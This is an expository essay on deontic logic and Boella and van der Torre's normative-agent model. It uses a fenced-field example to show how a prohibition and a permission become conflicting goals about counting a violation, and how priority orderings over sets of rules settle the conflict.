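# Conflicting goals from obligations and permissions in a normative agent, and how the agent chooses between them

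## What are obligations, permissions and a normative agent?

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, usually under a condition. Legal codes often contain one norm that forbids an act in general and another that permits it in particular circumstances. As a running example, suppose a legal system forbids people to enter a fenced field but permits them to enter a fenced field beside a river. If someone climbs over a fence into a field beside a river, both norms apply, and a theory of norms should explain which prevails and why.

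Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre use this example in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* to illustrate a theory they developed in a series of papers between 2003 and 2008. They treat the legal system as an agent that has beliefs, desires and goals and decides what to count as a violation. The prohibition gives this agent the goal of counting the entry as a violation, and the permission gives it the goal of not doing so. The agent cannot have both goals, so a priority ordering, which ranks its rules, determines which one it follows. The theory builds on older ideas in logic and legal philosophy about what permissions and violations are.

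### Permission as the absence of a prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, has one basic operator, O, where Op means that p is obligatory. The system uses O to define the other two notions. An act is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory (Fp = O¬p), and permitted when not doing it is not obligatory (Pp = ¬O¬p). For example, if p is "the walker enters the field", the walker may enter if and only if staying out is not obligatory.

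Logicians took this scheme from the study of necessity and possibility, where a proposition is possible if its negation is not necessary. According to Gabbay, Horty and colleagues in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, fourteenth-century philosophers already used it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it a modern symbolic form in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual axioms, which add two principles about obligation to ordinary propositional logic. If an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). Nothing is obligatory together with its negation: Op → ¬O¬p. A further rule, mostly a technical convenience, makes every theorem obligatory.

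Obligation, prohibition and permission can be described using possible worlds. At least one world is always acceptable from the standpoint of ours. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, forbidden if it happens in none, and permitted if it happens in at least one.

The riverside field is a problem for this system because permission is the negation of prohibition, so a lawgiver who forbids and permits the same act contradicts himself. Suppose we write the two norms as "if the field is fenced, then O¬p" and "if the field is fenced and beside a river, then Pp", reading both as ordinary if-then statements. For a fenced field on a riverbank, they yield both O¬p and ¬O¬p. We can avoid the contradiction by restricting the prohibition to fenced fields away from rivers, but then each new exception requires another rewrite, and the formulas no longer match the two norms that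 the lawgiver issued. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, identify the underlying limitation as standard deontic logic having symbols for the obligations and permissions that hold in a situation, but none for the norms that give rise to them.

### Weak and strong permission

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, von Wright (1963) rejected his earlier view that permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, because nobody can list all possible acts. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and a lawgiver may then have to consider, say, whether to permit the use of tobacco. So for any authority, there are many acts whose status it has never considered.

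An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted, roughly, when the authority has considered it and decided to permit it. If our legal system has no norm about crossing unfenced meadows, crossing one is only weakly permitted. Entering the fenced field by the river is strongly permitted, because a norm explicitly permits it. On von Wright's view, only strong permissions are norms.

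One detail of his definition matters here. For von Wright a strongly permitted act is, by definition, also not forbidden. That clause would settle the riverside case by stipulation, since one of our two norms does forbid entering fenced fields. From here on, then, a strong permission is simply an explicit one, whether or not some other norm forbids the same act. (Logicians also use "strong permission" in a different sense, which *Obligation, free choice and the logic of weakest permissions* sets apart from von Wright's.)

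Von Wright thought that an authority that permits an act at least declares that it will tolerate it. If the authority also forbids other people to hinder the walker, the walker has a right in von Wright's technical sense, and if it orders them to make the entry possible, he has a claim. Toleration itself can be a mere statement of intention or a promise not to interfere. If it is a promise, the normative part of the permission is a prohibition that the authority addresses to itself. Von Wright found something like this attractive but took no final position, partly because he doubted that anyone can literally issue prescriptions to himself. The suggestion anticipates what comes later, since it makes permission a matter of how the authority will behave towards the walker.

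*Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) quotes the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio on why a lawgiver would issue permissions. Bobbio held that permissive norms are subsidiary, in that they presuppose imperative norms (commands and prohibitions) and serve to cancel an imperative in certain circumstances or for certain people. A permission may repeal an earlier imperative. It may also limit an imperative enacted at the same time, as the river norm does if the lawgiver enacts it together with the prohibition on entering fenced fields.

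A permission as exception is a strong permission that suspends a prohibition or an obligation in some circumstances. Hansen and van der Torre consider this the main role of permissive norms in legal systems, and in their example the exception has its own exception. The law forbids killing, permits it in self-defence, and forbids it again if the person killed is a policeman. Bobbio's account seems too narrow as a general theory because, as the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin argued in 1986, a permission can serve a purpose even where nothing yet forbids the act. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023), in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, accordingly list permission as exception as one of several varieties. It is the variety that produces the conflict in the riverside field.

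### Obligation and violation

In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation by what happens when someone fails to comply. As Smiley summarizes the idea in *Relative necessity*, an act is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. If s stands for "the sanction applies" and □ for "necessarily", then Op ("p is obligatory") means □(¬p → s). When p stands for entering the field, entry is forbidden if □(p → s), meaning that it necessarily brings the sanction.

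Anderson needed only one axiom about the sanction s, that it can be avoided (¬□s). This axiom rules out conflicting obligations. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, doing p and omitting p would each necessarily lead to the sanction, so no one could avoid it. An act is permitted if it is possible to do it without incurring the sanction.

This definition works well as logic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about whether it explains obligation. If s means "someone has violated a norm", the definition may be circular, because s already contains the notion of obligation. If s means liability to punishment, the circularity is harder to find, but it is doubtful that an act is obligatory because omitting it makes one liable to punishment. It is also uncertain what kind of necessity □ expresses, since many people climb over fences and nothing happens to them.

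Boella and van der Torre say that Anderson inspired their link between obligation and violation, but they drop the necessity. They introduce a violation variable, V(x), which is true when the normative agent decides to count x as a violation by the bearer, the person the norm addresses. An obligation gives the normative agent a motive to make V(x) true and impose a sanction when the bearer does not comply. The normative agent may still fail to recognise the violation, or recognise it and impose no sanction. This fits real trespassers better, but it probably does not remove the worry about circularity altogether, since counting an act as a violation presumably means counting it as a breach of some norm.

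### The legal system as an agent

If violation depends on a decision, someone has to make that decision. Boella and van der Torre call this decision-maker the normative agent. Von Wright had already called the authority behind a prescription an agent, because prescriptions come into being through action. His authority acts by issuing norms, while the normative agent also responds to what people do afterwards. Boella and van der Torre picture the bearer of an obligation as playing a game with the normative agent.

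Their reasons for this picture come largely from social theory. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi describes a social order as a pattern of interaction that lets some agents satisfy their interests, such as avoiding accidents. Boella and van der Torre assume that people delegate these interests to the normative system, where they become its goals and the content of obligations. But such an order lasts only if someone restores it whenever people deviate. So people also attribute to the system the ability to enforce its norms on its own initiative, along with the subgoals of counting deviant behaviour as a violation and sanctioning it.

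The other reason is prediction. In *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, Boella and van der Torre borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a way to predict what something will do by treating it as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expecting it to act on them. A person standing at the fence can treat the legal system this way. In their example, he wants to enter the field, but he wants even more to avoid a sanction. He stays out if he expects the normative agent to count his entry as a violation and sanction him, and climbs over if he expects the river permission to prevail.

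This reasoning requires him to know the normative agent's goals. An ordinary person's goals are private, and others must infer them from behaviour. Boella and van der Torre argue that norms cannot be private in this way, because hidden norms could not sustain a social order. The normative agent's beliefs, desires and goals are therefore public, and it has them only because the community collectively attributes them to it.

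Treating a normative system as an agent is a modelling choice. The definition Boella and van der Torre start from, due to the logicians Andrew Jones and José Carmo, is closer to the usual concept and requires only agents who can violate the norms that govern their interactions. The metaphor does not imply that a legal system has a mind. Dennett's stance does not require one, since people also call a screw unwilling. Nor does the metaphor imply that the system can act by itself. Boella and van der Torre acknowledge that social entities act only through their members and representatives, so when "the normative agent decides", a police officer or a judge makes the decision. In its simplest form, the model has a single authority, so it cannot represent two judges who would rule differently on the same trespass.

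Here, "normative agent" means the authority, modelled as an agent, unless the text states otherwise. In the literature, the term can also mean an ordinary agent that takes norms into account when it decides what to do. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe systems of such agents, each of which can decide whether to follow the norms. The walker at the fence is a normative agent in this second sense.

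### Rules, goals and desires

The normative agent's attitudes are conditional rules of the form "if this condition holds, then this result". They resemble what von Wright called hypothetical norms. An order to shut the window is categorical, but an order to shut it if it starts raining is hypothetical, because it has a condition beyond the opportunity to act. Most legal norms have such conditions. In the theory, a rule works like an instruction for passing from a situation to a result, rather than a statement that could be true or false. It has no effect when its condition does not hold.

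Belief rules classify things. In a legal system, for example, a fenced field may count as somebody's property, so the prohibition can refer to property without mentioning fences. Boella and van der Torre point out that the lawgiver could also handle the river case by declaring that a fenced field beside a river is not property, so the prohibition would not apply to it. With a permission to enter property beside a river, the field is still property and the prohibition still applies, so only the permission creates a conflict between goals.

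Goals and desires are the two kinds of motivation. They have the same form, but goals take precedence over desires. Specifically, if removing the motivations that two sets share leaves only goals in one and only desires in the other, the agent prefers the set with the goals.

The difference between goals and desires matters even for a single prohibition, such as a ban on entering fenced fields. Boella and van der Torre give the normative agent a desire that there be no violations and a desire not to sanction. Without these desires, it might punish people who had stayed out of the field, and nobody would gain anything by complying. The agent also has the goals of counting entry into a fenced field as a violation and sanctioning what it has counted as one. When a walker enters a fenced field far from any river, these goals conflict with the two desires, and the agent acts on the goals. On the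 riverbank, the permission adds the rule that entry there should not count as a violation. That rule is also a goal, so the agent cannot resolve the conflict by putting goals before desires.

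## How can the same act be both a violation and not a violation?

The conflict at the river arises from Boella and van der Torre's definition of obligation. The definition also covers prohibitions, since a prohibition is an obligation to refrain from an act.

### The six clauses of an obligation

O(x, s | Y) stands for an obligation to see to it that x, with sanction s for failure, in circumstances Y. For the fenced field, x is staying out, s might be a fine, and Y is the presence of a fence. In their 2005 version, Boella and van der Torre hold that such an obligation exists exactly when six conditions are met:

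1. If Y, the normative agent desires x and has x as a goal, and it has made the bearer responsible for that goal.
2. If Y and the bearer fails to do x, the normative agent desires to count the failure as a violation, V(¬x), and has this as a goal.
3. Whatever the circumstances, the normative agent desires that V(¬x) be false.
4. If Y and the normative agent has decided on V(¬x), it desires to impose s and has this as a goal.
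5. If Y, the normative agent desires not to impose s.
6. If Y, the bearer desires not to suffer s.

Clause 1 is the core, and it rests on the principle that the normative agent's wish is the bearer's command. A legal system has many goals, most of which don't concern the walker, so the clause must also make him responsible for this one. Clauses 2 and 4 serve the same end and keep the verdict separate from the punishment.

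Clauses 3 and 5 restrain the normative agent. Clause 3 requires the authority to desire that there be no violations, so merely having no desire to find them is not enough. Clause 6 concerns the bearer, because a fine will not keep out a walker who does not mind paying it.

*Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003), a paper about access to shared computing resources, works through a small case in which these motives interact. The bearer is obliged to bring something about and would rather do nothing, but he dislikes the sanction more than the effort. If he complies, the normative agent does best to take no action, since a sanction would achieve nothing and frustrate its desire not to sanction. If he does not comply, it does best to count a violation and impose the sanction, although this frustrates both of its restraining desires. The bearer predicts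 these responses, so he complies.

### Permission as a goal

A permission P(x | Y) holds if, whenever Y is the case and the bearer does x, the normative agent has the goal of not counting x as a violation. The definition includes no sanction and requires nothing of the bearer, who need not even want to do x.

The definition of permission uses the violation variable from the definition of obligation, which makes a permission an exception to another norm. Boella and van der Torre give the example of a permission to use a computing resource if one has authorisation, which presupposes a general prohibition on using it. Such a permission changes the normative agent's goals.

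*Permission vs authorization*, a set of slides by Boella and van der Torre, traces the idea of permission as exception to a 2003 paper of theirs. It concludes that only someone with control over whatever an obligation concerns can oblige or permit, because obligations rest on sanctions and sanctions require that control. A passer-by who tells the walker to go ahead therefore gives no permission, because he doesn't decide whether the walker's act counts as a violation.

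If a permission and a prohibition are both goals about the violation variable, they can conflict directly. Hansen and van der Torre point out that if permissions are kept in a separate list, a logic that resolves conflicts only among obligations does not use that list, so the prohibition on killing still applies to someone who kills in self-defence. When permissions are goals, the ban on killing a policeman even in self-defence can be a third goal about the same variable.

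### The fenced field as six rules

In Boella and van der Torre's notation for the fenced field example, V is short for V(trespass), the decision to count the walker's entry as a violation.

| Rule | If | Then | Kind of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | fenced | no trespass | goal and desire |
| g2 | fenced and trespass | V | goal and desire |
| g3 | always | not V | desire only |
| g4 | fenced and V | sanction | goal and desire |
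| g5 | fenced | no sanction | desire only |
| g6 | fenced, river and trespass | not V | goal and desire |

Rules g1 to g5 correspond to the first five clauses of the obligation. The walker's desire not to be sanctioned satisfies clause 6. Rule g6 is the permission and does not correspond to clause 6.

In a fenced field far from any river, g2 leads to V, which triggers g4, so the walker faces a sanction. If he enters an unfenced field, none of the goals applies, and g3 leaves V false.

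Beside the river, the conditions of both g2 and g6 hold, since g2 requires only a fence and an entry. Boella and van der Torre work in input/output logic, a family of logics that takes facts as input and returns what a set of conditional norms makes obligatory or permitted. Their version includes a principle called strengthening of the input, by which "if p then r" implies "if p and q then r". The rule for fenced fields therefore also applies to fenced fields beside rivers, so on the same facts g2 yields V and g6 yields not V.

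In the paper's example, g6 ranks above g2. V is therefore false, so g4 does not apply, and g5 ensures that the walker is not punished.

The permission does not change g1. Beside the river, the legal system still has the goal that people stay out of fenced fields, but it does not count their entry as a violation. (Boella and van der Torre keep "no trespass" among the results even after the walker has entered, though strictly their own requirement that results be consistent with the facts should remove it.) Leaving g1 unchanged seems right for a reluctant permission. It fits less well where the lawgiver wants people to reach the water, and one would then presumably have to amend g1 too.

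By the six clauses, the walker at the river is no longer under an obligation to stay out. An obligation needs all six to hold, and clause 2 fails for riverside fields once g6 prevails over g2. The permission therefore cancels the obligation for those fields, but the obligation still holds for every other fenced field.

### Three readings of the conflict

In the model, the same entry cannot be both a violation and not a violation. V is a decision variable, so the normative agent directly settles whether it is true. In the 2003 version, Boella and van der Torre require decisions to be complete, which means that an agent chooses either the variable or its negation for each of its decision variables. The normative agent therefore reaches only one verdict on a walker who has climbed the fence.

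The sentence could also describe two goals that one agent cannot both achieve, and this is the real problem at the river. Having such goals is not a contradiction. Far from the river, for example, the walker wants to enter the field and to avoid a sanction, but he cannot do both. The normative agent likewise has g2 and g6 and must leave one of them unfulfilled. Both rules apply only when someone enters, so the agent doesn't have to choose until then, and a legal code could contain this conflict for decades without anyone noticing.

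Two authorities might also reach different verdicts on the same act. The 2003 notation allows for this by giving each violation variable two labels, one for the bearer and one for the authority. If the parish counts the entry as a violation and the county does not, two separate variables have different values, and both verdicts can stand. This is harder when one authority answers to the other. The 2005 version has a single normative agent, so the variable needs a label only for the bearer. Even that label can remove a conflict. If the law forbids strangers to enter but permits the farmer's family, the two norms concern different people and never apply to the same variable.

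One could try to escape the conflict by labelling each violation with the norm it violates, but this would not help the walker much. Boella and van der Torre once defined violations this way, but dropped the label in *Policy Management*. With the label, the normative agent could declare that the entry violates the prohibition but not the permission. Nobody violates a permission by using it, so the second half of the verdict is trivially true, and the walker still does not know whether he will have to pay.

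### Why the standing desire is not a permission

Rules g3 and g6 have the same result, not V, and g3 has no conditions, so g3 might look like a permission to enter any field.

g3 is not a permission, because it is only a desire and a permission has to be a goal. Every obligation includes clause 3, the desire that there be no violation. If a desire were enough for a permission, every prohibition would come with an unconditional permission to do what it forbids.

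The two rules also behave differently. In an unfenced field, nothing opposes g3, so it determines the verdict, and the result resembles weak permission. If there is a fence, g2 applies and overrides g3, which is only a desire. A permission must be able to counter a prohibition, so it must be a motivation of the same rank.

Boella and van der Torre changed their definition of permission between 2003 and 2005. The formal definition in *Policy Management* (2003) requires a permission to be both a desire and a goal, although the informal description earlier in the paper mentions only the goal. The 2005 definition requires only the goal. Since g6 is both, the riverside entry is permitted under either definition. But an authority that had adopted the goal of letting riverside walkers go, without desiring to, would permit the entry only under the 2005 definition.

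The extra requirement might also matter when an agent's goals are tied. In the 2003 model, an agent compares its unfulfilled goals first, and its unfulfilled desires only if the goals come out equal. A prohibition is always backed by a desire, so a permission without one could be at a disadvantage in a tie. The authors do not give this as their reason for the requirement, and it may not have been.

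The definitions also differ on when a permission exists. In 2003, a permission exists if the right rule is among the normative agent's desires and goals. In 2005, the rule has to be among the results of those goals after the priority ordering is applied. If the legal system ranks g2 above g6, the walker has a permission that fails to override the prohibition under the earlier definition, but no permission at all under the later one, read literally. The earlier reading seems closer to how lawyers talk. Boella and van der Torre also still write in 2005 that a permission overrides a prohibition if its goal has higher priority, which suggests that a permission could exist without overriding the prohibition.

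A permission may also be hard to tell apart from lax enforcement. Suppose one legal system has g6, while another has only the prohibition and never sends anybody to check the riverbank. Walkers by the river go unpunished in both. In discussing how one authority can monitor another, Boella and van der Torre admit that nobody can prove that an agent has a certain goal, and that the only clue is whether it sanctions people. Their model distinguishes the two systems by what a walker should expect. Without g6, a normative agent that learned of the entry and acted on its goals would fine him, whereas with g6 ranked above g2, it would let him go even if it had seen him enter. The normative agent's goals are public, so the walker can learn from the enacted norms which system he lives under, without waiting to see who gets fined.

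### A contradiction in standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic cannot describe the river case as a choice between goals, because it defines the permission as the negation of the prohibition. The two norms therefore contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including every possible obligation. This is worse than a conflict between two obligations, because Op and O¬p contradict each other only under axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations. Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas can drop D and keep the rest of the logic. Dropping D does not remove the contradiction in the river case, which follows from the definition of permission alone.

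In Boella and van der Torre's model, O(stay out, s | fenced) and P(enter | fenced and river) are both true of the same legal system. The permission is no longer the negation of an obligation, so the pair implies only that the normative agent will have to choose whether to count it as a violation if somebody enters.

### What kind of conflict is it?

A common test for conflict between norms is whether the agent subject to them can comply with both. The walker at the river can do so by staying out, because this respects the prohibition and the permission does not require him to enter.

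The philosopher H. Hamner Hill thought this test was too narrow. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) explains that the test relies on obeying a norm, and a permission cannot be obeyed. Hill replaced obedience with conformity. People can conform to a permission either by doing the act or by not doing it. The prohibition is compatible only with not doing it, so Hill does find a conflict. His approach draws on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's idea that norms conflict when they act like opposing forces and one prevents another from serving its function.

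Hill distinguished three kinds of conflict. A contradiction occurs when someone has duties that he cannot jointly fulfil. A collision can occur between a duty and a permission, as in the riverside field. Competition is conflict between norms of distinct normative systems, which might describe the parish and the county if they are separate enough. Braga and colleagues illustrate collision with a protocol for software agents in which one norm requires every agent to bid for a task once someone announces it, and another allows agents not to bid. In their model, the two norms are compatible as long as the agents bid anyway, but become impossible to uphold together when an agent uses the permission. Similarly, the norms for the fenced field conflict only when someone climbs over.

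They also describe collisions as logically consistent, but write them in standard deontic logic as O(¬a) ∧ P(a). For the reason just given, this formula is inconsistent under the standard definition of P. They probably need P to stand for a strong permission with its own meaning, which would make the formula consistent.

The test of joint compliance works in the river example if one applies it to the normative agent. The walker can satisfy both norms by staying out of the river, but once he has entered, the normative agent cannot satisfy both g2 and g6, whatever it decides about V. Boella and van der Torre turn the two norms into goals, which moves the conflict from the person who has to follow the norms to the authority that has to apply them.

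In 1958, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross classified conflicts between norms by how much the norms overlap. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, restate his scheme in terms of a norm's grounds of application, which are all the acts it applies to. In a total-total conflict, the two norms apply to exactly the same acts. In a total-partial conflict, one norm applies to every act the other does, and to further acts as well. In an intersection, the norms share some acts, but each also applies to acts that the other does not.

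The river case is total-partial, because every entry into a fenced field beside a river is an entry into a fenced field. A permission to enter any field beside a river, fenced or not, would produce an intersection. The classification depends a little on wording. Olson and colleagues separate the behaviour a norm governs from the context in which it applies. They call a conflict direct, their equivalent of total-total, when the behaviour is the same and the contexts overlap. The river case is therefore direct if the behaviour is "entering" and the fence and the river are context, but total-partial if the behaviour is "entering a fenced field by a river".

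Two norms can overlap without conflicting. Suppose someone says "you must cook on Monday" and also "helping to cook is optional". Helping to cook is one way of cooking, so the norms overlap, but they do not conflict because the person can cook in some other way. A prohibition, by contrast, applies to every form of the act. If entering fenced fields is forbidden, so is entering fenced fields by rivers. A permission to enter the riverside fields therefore conflicts with the prohibition and has to be an exception to it.

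Once the walker is in the field, Ross's distinctions make no difference to the conflict the normative agent faces. Deleting "fenced" from the conditions of g6 turns the conflict into an intersection, and deleting "river" instead makes it total-total. In each case, when someone enters a fenced field beside a river, one goal requires V and another requires not V. The overlap may give a lawyer a reason to prefer one norm, but the rules do not determine which goal the normative agent gives up.

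## How does a priority ordering decide which goal wins?

Ranking norms to settle conflicts between them is a prominent idea in von Wright's work, but Hansen (2007) notes in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* that the exact mechanism has been hard to specify. This is partly because rules work together. In the river example, the goal of counting the entry as a violation (g2) also triggers the goal of sanctioning violations (g4), so the normative agent has to choose between whole sets of rules. Boella and van der Torre therefore define the priority ordering on sets.

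### From rules to a verdict

The procedure takes a set of rules Q, the facts of a situation S, and a priority ordering ≥. It has three steps, which use the notation out(Q′, S). This means everything that follows from applying the rules in Q′ to the facts, including what follows when one rule's result makes another rule apply.

1. Find the maximal consistent sets. In symbols, maxfamily(Q, S) contains the largest subsets Q′ of Q for which out(Q′, S) ∪ S is consistent. "Largest" means that adding any further rule would produce a contradiction.
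2. Keep the sets that rank highest. preffamily(Q, S, ≥) contains the members of maxfamily(Q, S) that no other member outranks.
3. Read off the results. outfamily(Q, S, ≥) contains out(Q′, S) for every Q′ in preffamily(Q, S, ≥).

(The printed definition swaps the names of the first two families in steps 2 and 3, which would make step 2 circular. The example that follows it shows the intended reading.)

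That example has three rules: always m (a), if p then n (b), and if o then not m (c). Suppose the facts include o but not p. Rules a and c then contradict each other, so the maximal consistent sets are {a, b} and {b, c}. Both sets include b because it doesn't apply here, so adding it to a or c causes no conflict. The ordering places {b, c} above {a, b}, so the output is "not m".

Rules whose conditions don't hold should not create conflicts. Hansen gives the example of two orders, one to put on boots when going outside and one to leave them off when staying in. A method that compares only what the rules demand finds a conflict between them, although nobody can be in both situations at once. In the method described here, only rules whose conditions hold contribute to the output, so both orders belong to the same consistent set.

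### The river case, set by set

Suppose a walker has climbed into a fenced field beside a river. The facts are "fenced", "river" and "trespass". Rule g1, the goal that people stay out, yields "no trespass", which contradicts the fact "trespass", so no consistent set contains it.

Three goals remain. g2 yields V (the entry counts as a violation), g6 yields not V, and g4 yields a sanction if V is true. The agent cannot keep both g2 and g6, so there are two candidate sets. The set {g2, g4} outputs V and a sanction. The set {g4, g6} outputs only not V, since g4 has no effect when there is no violation to sanction.

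The normative agent also has two restraining desires, g3 (no violations) and g5 (no sanctions). With these included, there are three candidates:

| Maximal consistent set | Output |
|---|---|
| {g2, g4} | V, sanction |
| {g2, g5} | V, no sanction |
| {g3, g4, g5, g6} | not V, no sanction |

The middle set describes an authority that declares a violation and then does nothing about it. This set ranks below {g2, g4} because it differs only in having the desire g5 in place of the goal g4, and goals take precedence over desires.

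In this comparison, "desires" has to mean motivations that are not also goals. If g2 and g6 counted as desires too, {g2, g4} and {g4, g6} would each outrank the other. Boella and van der Torre define goals and desires as disjoint sets, but in their example every goal is also a desire.

The precedence of goals cannot decide between the two remaining sets. Once we remove the shared rule g4, one set has the goal g2 and the other has the goal g6 and two desires.

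### From ranked rules to ranked sets

Boella and van der Torre give the permission priority by stating that {g6} > {g2}. Neither set is a candidate, because g4 can be added to each. The ordering must also be transitive and rank a set at least as high as any of its subsets, but these requirements don't rank {g4, g6} against {g2, g4} either. Read literally, the ordering lets both sets through step 2, and the procedure returns opposite verdicts on the walker.

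A judge has the same problem with a legal code. Hansen and van der Torre quote Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, who studied hierarchies of regulations in 1981, on the judge's need to compare one set of regulations with another when the code ranks only single regulations. They use the following rule to lift a ranking from rules to sets, where ⪯ compares single rules and ≤ compares sets:

B ≤ C if for every b in B∖C there is a c in C∖B with b ⪯ c.

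B is at most as good as C if, for every rule in B but not in C, some rule in C but not in B ranks at least as high. If we read {g6} > {g2} as saying that g6 ranks above g2, we can use this definition to compare {g2, g4} with {g4, g6}. The only rule in {g2, g4} that {g4, g6} lacks is g2, and g6 ranks above it, so {g2, g4} is at most as good as {g4, g6}. The reverse doesn't hold, because g2 ranks below g6. So {g4, g6} wins, provided the agent has no further preference that makes the two sets equally good.

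Including the desires does not change the result. The set {g3, g4, g5, g6} outranks {g2, g4} because g6 again matches g2 and nothing matches g6. The normative agent does not count the entry as a violation or sanction the walker. The rule also reproduces the ordering in the example with a, b and c, if b ranks above c and c above a.

Under this method, one high-ranking rule outweighs any number of lower ones. Suppose the ban on killing a policeman ranks above the permission to kill in self-defence, which ranks above the general ban on killing. If someone kills a policeman in self-defence, the choice is between the two bans together and the permission alone. The two bans win because the ban on killing a policeman outranks the permission. The general ban is therefore in force again, although it would lose to the permission on its own.

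The lifting rule works in the same way whether the ranks of single rules come from the norms or from the agent's own preferences.

### Does the published result follow?

Boella and van der Torre list the output for the walker who has entered the riverside field as no trespass, not V and no sanction. They derive it from g1, g5 and g6, in a calculation that is supposed to use only the normative agent's goals. If it uses only those goals, only "not V" follows from their definitions, and even that needs the lifting rule or something like it.

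"No trespass" is removed along with g1, because the walker has already entered. "No sanction" comes from g5, which is only a desire. The goals alone neither require the sanction nor rule it out. Including the desires, which the definitions allow, settles the question.

We get exactly the published list if we include the desires and require only that the output be consistent in itself. Boella and van der Torre mention this weaker consistency condition but set it aside. With both changes, rule g1 belongs to every candidate set, and "no trespass" stays in the output. The changes also give their published result for a fenced field away from the river, which is no trespass, V and a sanction, so they may have had this version in mind.

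Under the original definitions, the list is also correct for a riverside field that nobody has entered, where g1 yields "no trespass", g3 yields "not V" and g5 yields "no sanction".

Whether "no trespass" should remain an output after the agent trespasses depends on what an output means. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) describes a reading on which an obligation not to do something the agent has already done records a violation. Requiring outputs to be consistent with the facts removes these records, which is a serious drawback for a logic that has no other way to represent violations.

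The normative agent loses little, because V already records the violation. Keeping both records would even create a conflict at the river, where "no trespass" would mark the entry as a violation on Parent and van der Torre's reading, while V would be false. The stricter requirement therefore seems better for this theory, even though it does not produce the published list.

### What a winning permission leaves standing

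Beside the river, the winning permission cancels the obligation to stay out because clause 2 fails. The other five clauses still hold. For example, under clause 4, a normative agent that had decided on V anyway would still impose the sanction.

The obligation can hold for fenced fields in general but fail for fenced fields beside rivers, even though every rule about fenced fields also applies to those beside rivers. The obligation depends on which set of rules wins, and an additional fact, such as the river, can bring in a rule that changes the winner.

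The walker is then permitted to enter, which in the model differs from merely going unpunished. The permission makes V false, so the authority does not count his entry as a violation. In {g2, g5}, by contrast, the authority counts his entry as a violation but imposes no sanction, as in a pardon.

The permission is still rather limited. The legal system still has the goal that the walker stay out and holds him responsible for staying out. It could build a higher fence along the riverbank without breaking any of its six rules. In von Wright's terms, the walker has toleration but no right, because none of these rules forbids the farmer to block his way.

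Permission has a stronger effect in a version presented by Hansen and van der Torre, where it competes with the prohibition itself rather than with a goal about violations. If the permission ranks higher, the prohibition drops out of the preferred set. Permissions in this version can displace obligations but do not add any, so no obligation to stay out remains.

The legal system could also declare that a fenced field beside a river is not property. Boella and van der Torre again list "no trespass" and "no sanction" in the output, but by their definitions the output contains only "not V", because the counterparts of g1 and g5 in this design apply only to property. They correctly call the two legal systems equivalent, since the same violations hold in both. However, only the system with the permission keeps the goal that people stay out of the riverside field.

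A permission can also lose to an obligation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) describes a logic in which a lawgiver can list permissions in order of preference. If a contrary obligation blocks the first, the next one holds. For example, a lawgiver might prefer to let walkers cross the field anywhere and, failing that, along the bank. Similar lists of obligations state what someone must do after violating the first obligation. Nobody can violate a permission, so whether the next one applies depends on the other norms in force, not on what the walker has done.

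### Ties and unranked rules

Legal systems do not always rank every pair of norms, which is often harmless. In one of Hansen's examples, your mother asks you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your father wants no cucumbers, and your sister wants no spinach. Your mother's and sister's requests both outrank your father's, but neither outranks the other.

Hansen applies a method that Gerhard Brewka devised for default reasoning. It considers every complete ranking that respects the partial one, works down each from the top, and adds each request that is consistent with those already added. Whether your mother or your sister comes first, you end up with both of their requests, so you should buy cucumbers. (Hansen's commentary says spinach, but his formula says cucumbers.)

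The river case is harder because the unranked rules are the ones that conflict. If g2 and g6 are tied or incomparable, two sets remain, one yielding V and a sanction and the other yielding not V and no sanction. Boella and van der Torre describe two ways to combine the outputs. The cautious reading keeps only what all the outputs share, which here is nothing. The permissive reading keeps whatever appears in any of them, which here includes both V and not V.

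The definitions of obligation and permission do not specify which reading to use. On the cautious reading, the walker has no obligation to stay out of the riverside field, because clause 2 fails, but he has no strong permission to enter either. On the permissive reading, he has both the obligation to stay out and the strong permission to enter. The cautious result is at least consistent, but the lack of an obligation does not make the walker safe, because the normative agent still has to decide on V once he enters, and the ordering allows it to decide against him.

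Hansen also uses the cautious reading, but in a richer logic. If demands A and B conflict and neither outranks the other, neither is obligatory, but "A or B" is. In the river example, the agent would have to either count a violation and impose the sanction, or do neither, so it could not fine a walker whose entry does not count as a violation. Boella and van der Torre's simplified logic cannot express this either-or result, because each of its results is a single proposition or its negation.

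Under the lifting rule, the restraining desires g3 and g5 do not break the tie, even though letting the walker off satisfies both. If g2 and g6 are tied, g2 matches all of g6, g3 and g5, so the sets remain tied. If g2 and g6 are incomparable, neither set matches the other. An agent that compares its desires once its goals have tied, as in the 2003 model, could let the walker go for the sake of g3 and g5.

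A fixed policy can also prevent the tie. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a prohibition defeats a permission wherever the two partly overlap, regardless of which came first. For instance, if Karli says that you may share her medical records but must not upset her husband, you may share them only if doing so does not upset him. Similarly, if entering fenced fields were prohibited, a permission to enter any field beside a river would not cover the fenced ones.

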